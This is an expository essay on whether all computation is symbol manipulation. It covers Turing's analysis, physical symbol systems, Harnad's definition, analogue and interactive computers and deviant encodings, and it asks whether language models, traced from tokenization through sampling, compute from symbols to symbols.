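# Computation as symbols in, symbols out, and whether neural networks fit the description

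## What symbols, strings and neural networks are

An account of computation that goes back to the logicians of the 1930s defines it as turning strings of symbols into other strings of symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. Artificial neural networks are computer systems, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that do arithmetic on long lists of numbers. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are neural networks, and they fit this account awkwardly, which raises the question of whether a chatbot manipulates symbols. A person types text and receives text, which looks like symbols in and symbols out, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes what happens in between as a series of matrix multiplications, which consist of multiplication and addition on a very large scale.

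*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) shows one sentence in two forms. The first is a tree diagram of the kind linguists draw, with the words at the tips of the branches. The second is a block of 49 decimals that starts 0.15164, 0.30177, -0.016763, in which a reader could not find the verb. Whether the second form is in any way symbolic depends a good deal on what "symbol" means and which part of the system is being considered.

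### Symbols, strings and Turing machines

A symbol is a mark from a finite set, which computer scientists call an alphabet whether or not it contains letters. A symbol's shape only distinguishes it from other symbols and need not resemble what it stands for. The numeral 7, for example, doesn't look like seven things. In a 2023 radio interview, On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton, who has worked on neural networks since the 1970s, says a symbol's only property is that one can tell whether it is the same as another symbol or different.

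The set has to be finite because an infinite stock of marks would include some that differed by arbitrarily little, as the mathematician Alan Turing pointed out in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). How finely to divide the marks is partly a matter of choice. Turing observed that people normally treat 17, or a whole word, as a single symbol, although 17 could equally be called a sequence of two symbols.

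A string is a finite sequence of symbols. An alphabet of just *a* and *b* can form infinitely many strings, such as *b*, *abba* and *babab*. A function from strings to strings pairs every string with exactly one output string. Reversal, for example, pairs QMZ with ZMQ. The function doesn't specify how to get from input to output, so quite different procedures can compute the same function.

A Turing machine is an idealised device for carrying out such procedures. Turing modelled it on a person calculating on squared paper. It has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each blank or bearing one symbol, and it scans one square at a time. It follows a finite table of rules. For a given state and scanned symbol, the rule fixes what to write on the square, whether to move one square left or right, and which state comes next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of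 Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, the logician Emil Post added the convention that the machine halts when the table has no rule for its current state and scanned symbol. With that convention, three rules are enough to add one stroke to a row of strokes.

| State | Scanned square | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stroke | stroke | right | A |
| A | blank | stroke | left | B |
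| B | stroke | stroke | left | B |

The machine starts in state A on the leftmost of three strokes. The first rule moves it right across the strokes without changing them. At the first blank, the second rule makes it write a stroke, move left and switch to state B. The third rule moves it left across the row, now four strokes long, to the blank square before the first stroke. The machine stops there because the table has no rule for state B and a blank.

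If we read the strokes as a tally, the machine has added one to three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses n + 1 strokes for the number n, so that zero has a mark, and on that reading the same table has added one to two. The rules don't mention either number, and they would work the same way whatever the strokes stood for, even if they stood for nothing.

### Neural networks and tokens

A neural network holds its information in vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers such as (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). Griffiths, Lake and colleagues write in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that the basic idea has stayed the same since the field began. Simple units pass numbers to one another along one-way links, and each link has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its link and adds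 up the results. The unit's output, called its activation, depends on that sum.

Hinton takes Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, through the example of a network that has to tell photographs of birds from other photographs. A grey photograph of a thousand by a thousand pixels comes to a million numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Take a unit with links from six pixels, three in a column and three in the column to their right. Give the left-hand links a weight of +1 and the right-hand links a weight of -1. If the left pixels have a brightness of 0.9 and the right ones 0.1, the sum is 2.7 - 0.3 = 2.4. If all six are equally bright, the sum is 0. The unit therefore responds to a small vertical edge in the picture. Before passing the sum on, it applies a simple fixed function, and a common choice turns negative sums into zero and leaves the others alone. (Some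 such step is necessary, because two rounds of plain multiplying and adding can always be rolled into one, and extra layers would then add nothing.)

Units are arranged in layers. The activations of one layer form a vector, the weights between two layers form a matrix (a rectangular table of numbers), and multiplying the vector by the matrix gives all the sums for the next layer at once. In the bird network, a second layer might respond to edges that meet in a point, as in a beak, or form a ring, as in an eye. A third layer might respond to a beak and an eye in the right positions for a head.

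Hinton sets these weights by hand to make the idea clear, but in practice training sets them. Training starts with random weights, so the network might give a 50 per cent probability that a picture of a bird shows a bird. One could then raise a single weight slightly, check on a few hundred pictures whether the answers improved (to 50.001 per cent, say), keep the change if they did, and move on to the next weight. With billions of weights, this would be far too slow. The method actually used, backpropagation, applies calculus to the error in the output to work out, for all the weights at once, whether to raise or lower each one. After many small adjustments, the network can recognise birds without an engineer having written any rule about beaks.

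A language model is a neural network for text. Since it works on numbers, a preliminary step splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with an integer. A token is one item of a fixed vocabulary, usually a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which become 359, 71 and 66291. A token need not mean anything by itself. The integers are labels, and nothing in the model depends on 71 being smaller than 359. Tokens are therefore symbols in the sense defined above.

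The network then assigns each token a vector, called its embedding, in which the sizes of the numbers do matter. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton write in *Deep Learning for AI* that if Tuesday and Thursday have very similar vectors, they will have very similar effects on the other vectors in the network. What the network has learned about one day therefore carries over to the other. Bare labels don't allow this, because two labels either match or differ. After many layers of arithmetic, the network produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. During training, the network predicts the next token in existing text, and large models routinely go through trillions of tokens. This stage needs no human labelling, because the text already contains the right answer.

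### Three claims about symbols in neural networks

Someone who calls a neural network a symbol manipulator may be making any of three claims, and people often run them together.

The boundary claim is that the network's inputs and outputs are symbols. For a language model, the argument for it is based on the tokens. The claim is less obvious for the bird network, whose input is a grid of brightness values.

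The hardware claim is that every step of a neural network run on a digital computer is a manipulation of bits, and so of symbols. The computer stores each weight and activation as a row of 0s and 1s, and its chips multiply and add using logic gates, tiny circuits that follow fixed rules. Philosophers say that a physical system "implements" the abstract computation it carries out, so the chips implement the network's arithmetic by manipulating bits.

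The representation claim says that the states a network uses to represent its subject matter, such as birds, weekdays or sums, are themselves structured out of symbols. An older kind of AI program has states like this. Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, gives the example of a program in the language LISP that might represent a circus by an expression with the parts (ELEPHANT CLYDE) and (LOCATION BIG-TOP). Each word in the expression is a unit that the program operates on, and it also stands for something. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, had such programs in mind when they wrote of a physical symbol system, a machine that stores, combines and transforms symbol structures which can stand for things. They use "symbol" more narrowly than the definition above, since for them a mark that designates nothing is not a symbol.

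In the neural networks that interest Chalmers, by contrast, the units that the computation operates on are too small to represent anything alone. A pattern of activity over many units represents an elephant. A computer also stores the LISP word ELEPHANT as a pattern, of eight bits in Chalmers's example, but any other eight bits would work as well if the program used them consistently. Chalmers argues that swapping the network's elephant pattern with its dog pattern would stop the network from working properly, because each active unit has effects of its own.

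A person can accept the boundary claim or the hardware claim and still deny the representation claim. In the first case, one can agree that an interpreter hears and speaks words while doubting that the thinking in between consists of words. The hardware claim is similar, since one can agree that a digital photograph of a face is made entirely of bits but doubt that it depicts the face by combining symbols for eyes, nose and mouth. Chalmers makes this point about hardware for neural networks. Researchers usually write them as programs for ordinary computers, but Chalmers thinks this makes them no less connectionist ("connectionism" is the older name for the neural-network approach).

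Part of the confusion comes from two uses of the word "symbol." In one common usage, a 1 on a Turing machine's tape is a symbol even if it represents nothing. Chalmers notes that people more often mean a mark that also carries content. The claim about hardware requires only the first sense, so arguing from "it is all bits" to "it thinks in symbols" switches from the first sense to the second.

The representation claim concerns the form of the network's states, and also leaves largely open how one state turns into the next. In a later commentary, *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers separates these two issues for human thought. One hypothesis is that a thought such as "Biden is president" has parts, one for Biden and one for being president, which can recombine in other thoughts. The other adds that thinking operates directly on those parts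 as indivisible units. Chalmers accepts the first and rejects the second, and suggests that today's language models arguably combine structured representations with computation on something finer-grained. On that view, the representation claim could be true of a network that does not compute by applying rules to symbols.

People who hold that all computation is symbol manipulation use the hardware claim to include neural networks. Those who describe a language model as computing from symbols to symbols rely mainly on the boundary claim. Critics who find the description too broad may grant both claims but complain that we learn little about neural networks in particular from either.

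The representation claim matters most to people who want to know how networks or minds work. Newell and Simon held that general intelligence requires symbol structures. Bengio and colleagues accept that people communicate in symbols, but hold that a network converts the symbols into vectors and computes with those. Griffiths and colleagues use symbols to describe the problems that people and networks solve, and regard the processes inside a network as subsymbolic, or below the level of symbols. McCoy and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis to test on real models. They replace a network's vectors with ones built from an explicit symbol structure and check whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

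## The case that all computation is symbol manipulation

The case that all computation is symbol manipulation starts from Turing's 1936 analysis of what a person does when calculating. Turing called such a person a computer. *On More or Less Appropriate Notions of 'Computation'* (Gravell and Gruner, 2018) finds the same usage in Leibniz, who hoped that two philosophers in dispute would one day sit down at the abacus like two computers and say "let us calculate". Turing needed the analysis to prove that no mechanical procedure could decide, for every formula of a standard system of logic, whether the formula is provable. To rule out every possible procedure, he had to know what all procedures have in common.

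### Turing's clerk

Turing argues that a clerk doing sums on squared paper needs only a single row of squares, so a tape can replace the paper. He then looks for the limits that apply to any clerk.

One of Turing's limits is that the alphabet must be finite, which he supports with a geometric argument in a footnote. He treats a symbol as a patch of ink inside a square one unit wide, with an endless supply of ink just outside it. The distance between two symbols is the work needed to turn one into the other, where moving a unit area of ink a unit distance takes one unit of work. By this measure, any infinite collection of symbols must contain pairs that are arbitrarily close together, so a clerk with ordinary eyesight would confuse some of them.

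Turing also supposes that the clerk can take in at most some number B of squares at once, and has to look again to see more. We can't tell at a glance whether a row of 9s has fifteen digits or sixteen. A reader who meets a reference to Theorem 157767733443477 in a very long paper has to find the theorem by comparing numbers figure by figure. Recognising a long number therefore can't count as a single step.

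Turing next supposes that the clerk has only finitely many "states of mind" that matter to the calculation. As with the marks, he argues that if there were infinitely many, some would be so close that the clerk would confuse them. This argument is less convincing for states of mind than for marks, since nobody has a measure of distance between thoughts. But Turing adds that the restriction has little effect on what the clerk can compute, because the clerk can always replace a complicated state of mind with more writing on the tape.

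Finally, he breaks the work into steps so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. In one step, the clerk changes at most one symbol, or shifts attention to a square within some fixed distance L of a square already in view, and may also change state of mind. The current state of mind and the symbols in view determine the next step. Since there are finitely many states and finitely many arrangements of symbols over B squares, a finite table can list what to do in every case. A machine that follows the table will do everything the clerk does, and Turing says that the simpler kind of machine, which scans one square at a time, can compute the same sequence of figures.

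He also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on states of mind. A clerk can stop at any point, forget everything and resume later, as long as the clerk leaves a note explaining how to continue. Suppose the clerk does this after every step. The note and the tape together then contain everything needed to continue the calculation, and one can write them as a single string. Each step turns one such string into the next.

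We can write the run of the previous section's machine, which adds a stroke to a row of strokes, as a series of strings. If we use 1 for a stroke, an underscore for a blank, and put the letter of the current state just to the left of the scanned square, the strings are A111, 1A11, 11A1, 111A, 11B11, 1B111, B1111 and B_1111. Every step except the final move onto the blank follows one of three rules for rewriting the string. "A1" becomes "1A", "1A" at the right-hand end becomes "B11", and "1B" becomes "B1". On this view, computation is just changing strings by rules about shapes.

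Turing wrote that any such argument must come down to an appeal to intuition, which he called "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". His argument also assumes symbols from the start, since it opens with the remark that people normally compute by writing them on paper. Turing adds that a clerk's work with symbols, however elaborate, breaks down into tiny steps from a finite table. This is a strong reason to think that no clerk can compute more than a Turing machine can, but a weaker reason to think that everything worth calling computation uses symbols, because Turing didn't look at anything that computes without them.

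The limits also matter more than the phrase "symbol manipulation" suggests. A machine with infinitely many states could have a different state for every possible input, each with the right answer built in, so it could "compute" any function while still manipulating symbols. In a discussion under the blog post *Turing, symbol manipulation, and computation* (2008), the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa separates two claims that people tend to merge: that computation is symbol manipulation, which anyone may stipulate, and that Turing defined it this way in 1936.

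### The agreement of other definitions

Turing started from a clerk with a tape, but other logicians in the 1930s tried to define mechanical procedures in different ways. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation in which every expression is a function and one calculates by substituting expressions into one another. Kurt Gödel used recursive functions, which build complicated functions on the whole numbers out of simple ones. For example, the equations a + 0 = a and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1 define addition. Using the second equation twice and the first once turns 3 + 2 into 3 + 1 + 1, which is 5.

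These definitions all describe the same functions. *A critical survey of some competing accounts of concrete digital computation* (Fresco, 2013) lists five equivalent models, including Emil Post's machines and Stephen Kleene's formal systems. Turing outlined the proof for the lambda calculus in an appendix to his paper. Suppose a lambda expression defines a sequence of 0s and 1s, so that applying it to n gives the expression for 1 if the nth figure is 0 and the expression for 2 if the nth figure is 1. Turing describes a machine that writes down the expression applied to n, works through every expression that the substitution rules can turn it into, and compares each with the expressions for 1 and 2. Eventually one matches, and the machine can print the figure and go on to the next. A second proof shows the converse, that a lambda expression can define any sequence of 0s and 1s that a machine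 can compute.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, the agreement surprised the logicians, who took it as evidence that they had found the right definition. It is good evidence, because if the tape had been an arbitrary choice, other starting points would probably have given a larger or smaller set of functions. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that Turing machines can carry out every mechanical procedure. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepts it because of this agreement, and his *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation* (1994) describes it as a conjecture with inductive support, which a counterexample could still overturn.

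But the agreement is only about which functions are computable, not about what a physical object has to do to compute one. For that reason, Fresco considers an analysis of the mind that relies on the mathematics alone incomplete at best. The definitions also weren't entirely independent, since all of them were attempts to capture procedures that a person could follow by rule. Lambda expressions are strings of symbols, as are the contents of a tape. Gödel's equations are about numbers, which aren't marks, but anyone who works through them on paper will use numerals.

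### Newell and Simon's physical symbol systems

Newell and Simon moved the discussion from mathematics to machines in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They define symbols as physical patterns that can be parts of larger structures, which they call expressions. A physical symbol system contains a collection of expressions, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. The system exists in a wider world of objects.

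An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in a way that depends on it. In a chess program, for example, an expression designates a square if the program can use the expression to find out which piece stands there. An expression can also designate a process, and the system interprets the expression when it carries out that process, as a computer does when it runs a stored program.

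This second requirement makes the definition demanding. Fresco notes that Newell and Simon regarded physical symbol systems as instances of Turing's universal machine, a single machine that can read a description of any other Turing machine and imitate it. The stroke-adding machine manipulates symbols, but it falls short of the definition because no expression on its tape could make it do anything other than its one task.

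Newell and Simon then proposed that the resources of a physical symbol system are both necessary and sufficient for "general intelligent action", by which they meant action of the same scope as human action. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any such system, if large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence. They called this the physical symbol system hypothesis and offered it as an empirical claim, like biology's claim that all living things consist of cells.

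For sufficiency they relied on AI programs that solved problems by heuristic search, which means building and changing symbol structures, guided by rules of thumb, until one of the structures is a solution. For necessity they cited psychologists' success in modelling human problem-solving with such programs, and the lack of any specific rival account. The second of these points has less force now that neural networks are the leading approach to AI, unless the networks are symbol systems too. (In a later defence of the hypothesis, Simon and Alonso Vera used "symbol" even more widely, for more or less any pattern that denotes something.)

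The hypothesis is about intelligence, so someone can think that all computation is symbol manipulation without accepting it. Harnad, for example, accepts the claim about computation but rejects the hypothesis.

### Harnad's definition

Harnad sums up computation as "implementation-independent, systematically interpretable, symbol manipulation", and each part of the phrase adds a condition.

The rules for manipulating the symbols must depend only on the symbols' shapes. Harnad compares this with learning arithmetic formally. A teacher introduces "0", "1", "+" and "=" as undefined terms and gives rules for combining them. Everyone in the room knows what the symbols mean, but pupils never use those meanings to justify a step.

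The shapes also have to be arbitrary, so that a symbol neither resembles what it means nor is causally connected to it. Harnad points out that without this condition, a cat on a mat could count as a symbol structure that means "a cat is on the mat", with the cat standing for itself. He also considers a machine that could work out 2 + 2 only while connected to two pairs of things, and would say that it merely gives an instance of 2 + 2. The shapes are arbitrary if one could replace every symbol with a different shape, keep the rules otherwise the same, and still have the same computation.

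A tally of three strokes resembles the number three in a way that the numeral 3 doesn't, so the stroke-adding machine seems to break the rule against resemblance. But it passes the replacement test, because crosses would work as well as strokes. The replacement test is probably the better way to understand the condition, given how often Turing used tallies.

The replacement test implies that computation doesn't depend on hardware, a property called "implementation-independence". If the particular shapes don't matter, neither does the material, so two machines with no parts in common can carry out the same computation.

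The last condition, systematic interpretability, is the most controversial, and Harnad concedes that people don't usually count it as part of the definition. It requires some way of reading the symbols that makes sense of them all together, in every formula and every sequence of formulas. This is harder than it sounds. If we swapped the meanings of "red" and "green" throughout written English, many sentences about grass and blood would be false, and we would have to change the meanings of other words to compensate. Harnad uses the condition to separate trivial computations from nontrivial ones. He adds that a suitable reading only has to exist, whether or not anyone finds it.

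This condition has stronger and weaker versions. Fresco reports that the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn required symbols to actually have an interpretation, not just to be capable of having one. Harnad's later notes, *Symbols, Objects and Features*, are less strict than his 1994 paper. They allow that a Turing machine could run a completely meaningless program, but add that the interesting programs are the ones people can make sense of.

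Harnad had been stricter about the rules in an earlier paper, *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), where he required a symbol system's rules to be strings of symbols themselves, stored in the system. A thermostat behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but that rule isn't stored anywhere in it, so it isn't a symbol system. Taken literally, this requirement would also exclude the stroke-adding machine, because its table is built into the machine rather than stored as symbols. Harnad didn't regard neural networks as symbol systems either, because their patterns of connections don't break down into parts that can be recombined according to a syntax.

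Conery (2010), in *Computation is symbol manipulation*, defends the same view for a general audience. According to students on Harnad's course, who discuss the essay in the comments on *What is Computation?* (2023), Conery describes a computation as a series of simple, well-defined steps towards the solution of a problem. Each step leads from one state to another, and the states consist of symbols. He insists that the states must have some structure, because otherwise any random collection of symbols would be a state and any two unrelated states would make a computation. The number of steps depends on the level of detail. Looking up a stored result may appear to be a single step, for example, but it consists of smaller ones, and one normally stops dividing steps when they are small enough for a machine to carry out.

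None of these definitions explains why a machine should need symbols. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Why "Computing" Requires Symbols*, was writing about the study of the mind, and Fresco sets out the main reason that he and others gave. A computer with a fixed list of inputs could store an answer for each one, but a finite machine can't do that when there is no limit to the number of inputs. It can deal with them if they are made of parts, such as "the daisies", "in the vase" and "on the table", and it has rules for the parts and how they combine. This is a good argument for inputs with parts, but it doesn't show that the parts have to be separate marks at every stage of the processing, which is what people dispute about neural networks.

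Harnad believes that thinking involves more than computation because of what he calls the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find only unknown characters explained by other unknown characters, and would never find out what any of them meant. He argues that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. Its symbols mean something only because people interpret them, whereas our thoughts are about things whether or not anyone interprets them. He finds support in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which Searle answers letters in Chinese by following rules about shapes, without understanding a word. Harnad suggests that our thoughts are connected to things through our ability to see, handle and name them. A robot with that ability would need sensors, which convert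 light or pressure into other signals, and in his view this conversion isn't computation. In *The ubiquity of computation*, Dietrich (1993) disputes the premise that computation lacks meaning. He argues that physical computation does involve meaning and that attacks on it as mere syntax are mistaken.

### Computers that work with continuous quantities

Some machines that people called computers didn't use symbols. The differential analyser, which Vannevar Bush and his colleagues completed at MIT in 1931, solved differential equations with shafts, gears and spinning discs. Its main components were integrators, each a small wheel resting on a flat disc. When the disc turns through a small angle dx, a wheel of radius r at a distance y from the disc's centre turns through y dx / r, so it turns faster the further out it is. If y changes while the disc is turning, the wheel's total rotation is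 the sum of these small turns, which is the integral of y with respect to x, divided by r. By linking the shafts of several integrators in a loop, engineers could make the shafts' rotations satisfy an equation and then read the solution off as a curve.

A shaft in the analyser can stop at any angle, and each angle represents a different value, so there is no finite alphabet. A larger quantity also requires a proportionally larger rotation, so the angles aren't arbitrary. The analyser therefore fails two of the conditions on symbol manipulation, even though it did the same job as a roomful of clerks.

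A common reply is that a digital computer can do whatever such a machine does, as accurately as anyone wants. In *Symbols, Objects and Features*, Harnad says that the approximation will never be perfect, because symbols are discrete, but that better hardware and models can always improve it. Continuous quantities are not in themselves an obstacle. Turing showed that a machine can print the digits of π without end, using the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − ...). He also noted that there is no general method of describing a real number, so his definition of a computable function doesn't extend to all real numbers.

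However, Harnad's own views make this reply hard to use. Harnad says that a computer can simulate a furnace as closely as one likes, but the simulation won't heat a house. By the same reasoning, the differential analyser doesn't manipulate symbols even though a digital simulation of it does. Calculation does differ from heating, since a simulated calculation produces a real answer. This means a digital computer can replace the analyser, but it doesn't show that the analyser gets its answer by manipulating symbols.

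Another reply is that the continuity makes no practical difference. Dietrich argues that we can measure the world only to a finite precision, so continuous descriptions of it are never necessary. Somebody reading the analyser's output would indeed write down a few digits. Gravell and Gruner similarly ask what infinite precision is worth if we can extract only a finite number of bits from the result, but they also warn that limits on measurement don't prove that nature lacks the precision. Even if the input settings and output readings are numerals, the discs and wheels in between work without any. The argument therefore supports the presence of symbols only in the machine's inputs and outputs, much as the boundary claim does for a neural network.

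The remaining option is to deny that the analyser computes. According to Fresco, the philosopher John Haugeland excluded analogue computers because they aren't formal systems, while Gravell and Gruner want a definition that allows for them. People can use the word either way. But if the analyser doesn't compute, then "all computation is symbol manipulation" is partly true by definition. The claim that all digital computation is symbol manipulation is more informative, and the differential analyser is not a counterexample to it.

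### Computers that interact with the world

A Turing machine, as textbooks usually present it, receives its whole input at the start and takes no further input before it stops. Much of what computers do depends on input that arrives while they run. Wegner (2010), in *The Evolution of Computation*, gives the example of driving home, where the driver has to respond to the road along the way. Nobody could write the input down in advance, because what the driver sees at the next corner depends on how they steered at the last one. Wegner and his colleague Dina Goldin conclude that computing a function, with one input and one output, is only part of computing. In their view, Turing's thesis was about mathematical functions, and computer scientists in the 1960s wrongly stretched it to cover everything that computers can do. *What is computation?* (2010), the opening statement of the symposium to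 which Wegner and Conery contributed, is less critical. It recommends the Turing machine as a model of most digital computers, whose running times it predicts well, but finds it less suited to interactive and continuous processes.

Wegner is right about functions from a single string to a single string. His point is compatible with the account of computation as symbol manipulation, because a stream of symbols still consists of symbols. A computer that steers a car receives sensor readings as batches of digits. After each batch, it applies its rules to the new digits and to what it has stored, sends digits to the steering and updates its memory. Each of these steps changes symbols according to their shape. We only have to replace "string" with "stream" in the account and allow the input to depend on earlier output.

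Turing's 1936 paper shows signs of this broader picture. The machines that interested him most never stop, and their output is an endless sequence of figures. He also mentions "choice machines", which pause at certain points until someone outside makes a choice. In one footnote he replaces a choice machine that looks for proofs with an automatic one that tries every possible series of choices in turn. This method works for proofs because the machine can check them in any order, but it wouldn't work for a car driving home, which can't repeat the trip to try other choices.

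Wegner makes the stronger claim that interactive machines are more powerful than Turing machines. Whether they are depends on what their surroundings supply. If a Turing machine could reproduce the behavior of the surroundings, a single Turing machine could simulate the computer and its surroundings together, and the combination would have no extra power. If the surroundings supplied answers that no Turing machine could compute, the combination could do more, but the extra power would come from outside the computer. Turing studied machines with access to such an "oracle" in 1939.

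### Work hidden in the encoding

The way someone writes the input can also provide outside help, making even a very simple machine seem to do the impossible. The standard example uses the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever.

Every program can be assigned a number, and no program can determine for every n whether program n halts when its input is n. Suppose that a program H could. We could then write a program D that runs H on its input n, then runs forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". D has a number too. When D's input is its own number, D runs forever if H outputs "halts" and halts if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong in either case, so H can't exist. Turing proved a closely related result, that no machine can determine from the description of an arbitrary machine whether that machine will ever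 print a 0.

Suppose somebody writes each program's number with an extra digit at the end. The digit is 1 if the program halts on its own number and 0 if it doesn't. If program 46 halts, its number is written 461, and if program 47 runs forever, its number is written 470. A Turing machine with a few rules can move to the end of the row, read the last digit and print it. If we read the input this way, the machine gives the right answer for every program and has "solved" the halting problem.

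Whoever wrote the digits had already worked out the answer, but it is hard to say which rule this breaks. The machine follows rules about shape, the shapes are arbitrary, and 461 has a consistent meaning. Harnad's condition that a systematic interpretation should exist, even if nobody finds it, doesn't exclude the case. There is no puzzle if we think of the machine as computing a function from strings to strings, because that function just copies the last digit. But to describe it as computing a function of numbers or programs, we need a rule for which strings may stand for which numbers or programs.

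The philosopher Stewart Shapiro proposed such a rule in *Acceptable Notation* (1982). A notation is acceptable if a Turing machine can count in it, meaning that it can turn the numeral for any n into the numeral for n + 1. Ordinary decimals, binary numerals and tallies are all acceptable. They all give the same computable functions, because a machine that can count in two notations can translate between them. To turn a numeral into a tally, it counts up from the numeral for 0, adding a stroke at each step, until it reaches the given numeral. To go back, it counts up from the numeral for 0 once for every stroke.

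No machine can count in the notation with the extra digit. If one could, we could find out whether program 46 halts by starting at 0, counting up 46 times and looking at the last digit. The same method would work for every program, and we know that no method does. Some restriction of this kind is essential. Shapiro proved that if every notation were acceptable, the only functions computable in all of them would be those that, with finitely many exceptions, either always give the same output or return their input.

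Michael Rescorla argued in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability* (2007) that the repair makes Turing's analysis circular. The analysis was supposed to explain what it is to compute a function of numbers. If it gives the right results only when we require that people can compute with the notation, it relies on the idea it was supposed to explain. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defended Turing against this charge in *Deviant Encodings and Turing's Analysis of Computability* (2010).

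Turing's own definition of a computable function mostly rules out the trick. He doesn't give the machine a numeral for n. The machine prints an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and the value of the function for n is the number of 1s between the nth 0 and the next. To compute the halting digits, the machine would have to produce them in order, with no help from an input. Turing discusses a similar sequence, whose figures record which machines go on printing figures forever. He says that it may be possible to calculate as many of its figures as one likes, but not by a uniform process, and that after a certain point one would need "an essentially new method" to get more.

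Rescorla's objection still applies to the more usual definition, in which the machine starts with a numeral on its tape. Someone who holds that computation is symbol manipulation can partly answer it by applying the definition only to strings. Saying that a machine adds numbers or classifies programs is then a further claim about what the strings stand for, and that claim requires an acceptable notation.

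## The case that neural networks compute from symbols to symbols

A language model fits the account of computation as symbol manipulation better than other kinds of neural network because it takes in a string and returns a string. The case that it fits rests on a boundary claim about its inputs and outputs and a hardware claim about the chips it runs on. To judge either claim, we need to follow a text through the model step by step.

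### From a prompt to the next token

A program called a tokenizer first turns the text into integers. Most tokenizers use a method called byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly replaces the most common pair of adjacent symbols with a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates it with the string *abcababc*. The most common pair is *ab*, so replacing it with *d* gives *dcddc*. The most common pair is now *dc*, and replacing it with *e* gives *ede*. These two steps shorten the string from eight symbols to three and expand the vocabulary from three symbols to five. Applied to a large collection of English text, the same procedure expands a vocabulary of about a hundred characters to tens of thousands of tokens. It depends only on the form of the symbols, and it loses no information, since we can expand *ede* back into the original string.

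The network looks up each integer in a table that has one row, called an embedding, for every vocabulary item. If the text has *m* tokens and each embedding has *d* numbers, the result is a grid of *m* rows and *d* columns, and each layer replaces it with a new grid of the same size. After the last layer, the program uses the bottom row, which by then reflects the whole text, to score every vocabulary item. Each item has a second vector for this purpose. The program multiplies each number in the bottom row by the number in the same position in the item's vector, then adds up the products. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that the items' vectors stay fixed after training while the bottom row changes with the text, so the same token can score high after one text and low after another.

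Suppose the vocabulary consists of *a*, *b* and a stop token, which ends the output. The input is *a*, the bottom row is (1, 1), and the items' vectors are (1, −1) for *a*, (1, 1) for *b* and (−1, 1) for the stop token. The scores are then 0, 2 and 0. To turn scores into probabilities, the program raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The results are 1, 7.389 and 1, which add up to 9.389. The probability of *b* is 7.389/9.389, or about 0.79, and the other two tokens have about 0.11 each.

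The program then chooses a token, either by always taking the likeliest one (greedy decoding) or by picking at random according to the probabilities. Many programs first divide the scores by a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the score of *b* doubles to 4 and its probability rises to about 0.96. As the temperature approaches 0, random choice becomes greedy decoding.

The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer string. If the scores after *b* are 0, 0 and 2, the stop token is the most likely, so greedy decoding answers *a* with *b* and stops. Random choice can give other answers. The program divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, each as long as that token's probability, then draws a number from the interval and chooses the token whose stretch contains it. After *a*, the stretch for *b* runs from 0.11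 to 0.89, so a draw of 0.42 gives *b*. After *b*, it runs only from 0.11 to 0.21, but a draw of 0.15 still gives a second *b*. If the next draw is 0.60, the program chooses the stop token, and the answer to *a* is *bb*.

### The model as a function on strings

With its weights fixed, the network computes a function from strings of tokens to probability distributions over the next token. A distribution is not itself a string, but the computer stores it as a list of numbers with finitely many digits, which someone could print out. If we also fix the rule for choosing tokens, the whole program computes a function from strings to strings. (Real programs limit the length of both the input and the output. Without a limit on the output, some inputs might never lead to a stop token.)

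Random choice changes this less than it might seem to. The draws usually come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a series of numbers that look random. Hydari and Iqbal describe the model's output as a sample from a distribution when the generator's state is not fixed. Once that state is fixed, along with the weights, the text, the decoding procedure and the details of the arithmetic, the output is a deterministic function of its inputs. In the toy example, a seed that leads to 0.42, 0.15 and 0.60 always turns *a* into *bb*. The seed is a string of digits, so we can treat it as part of the input.

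Nobody could store this function as a list of answers. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 strings of twenty tokens. Pylyshyn thought that a machine in this situation needs inputs made of parts, and tokens are such parts.

In practice, fixing the choice rule does not always produce the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which a Qwen model answered the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

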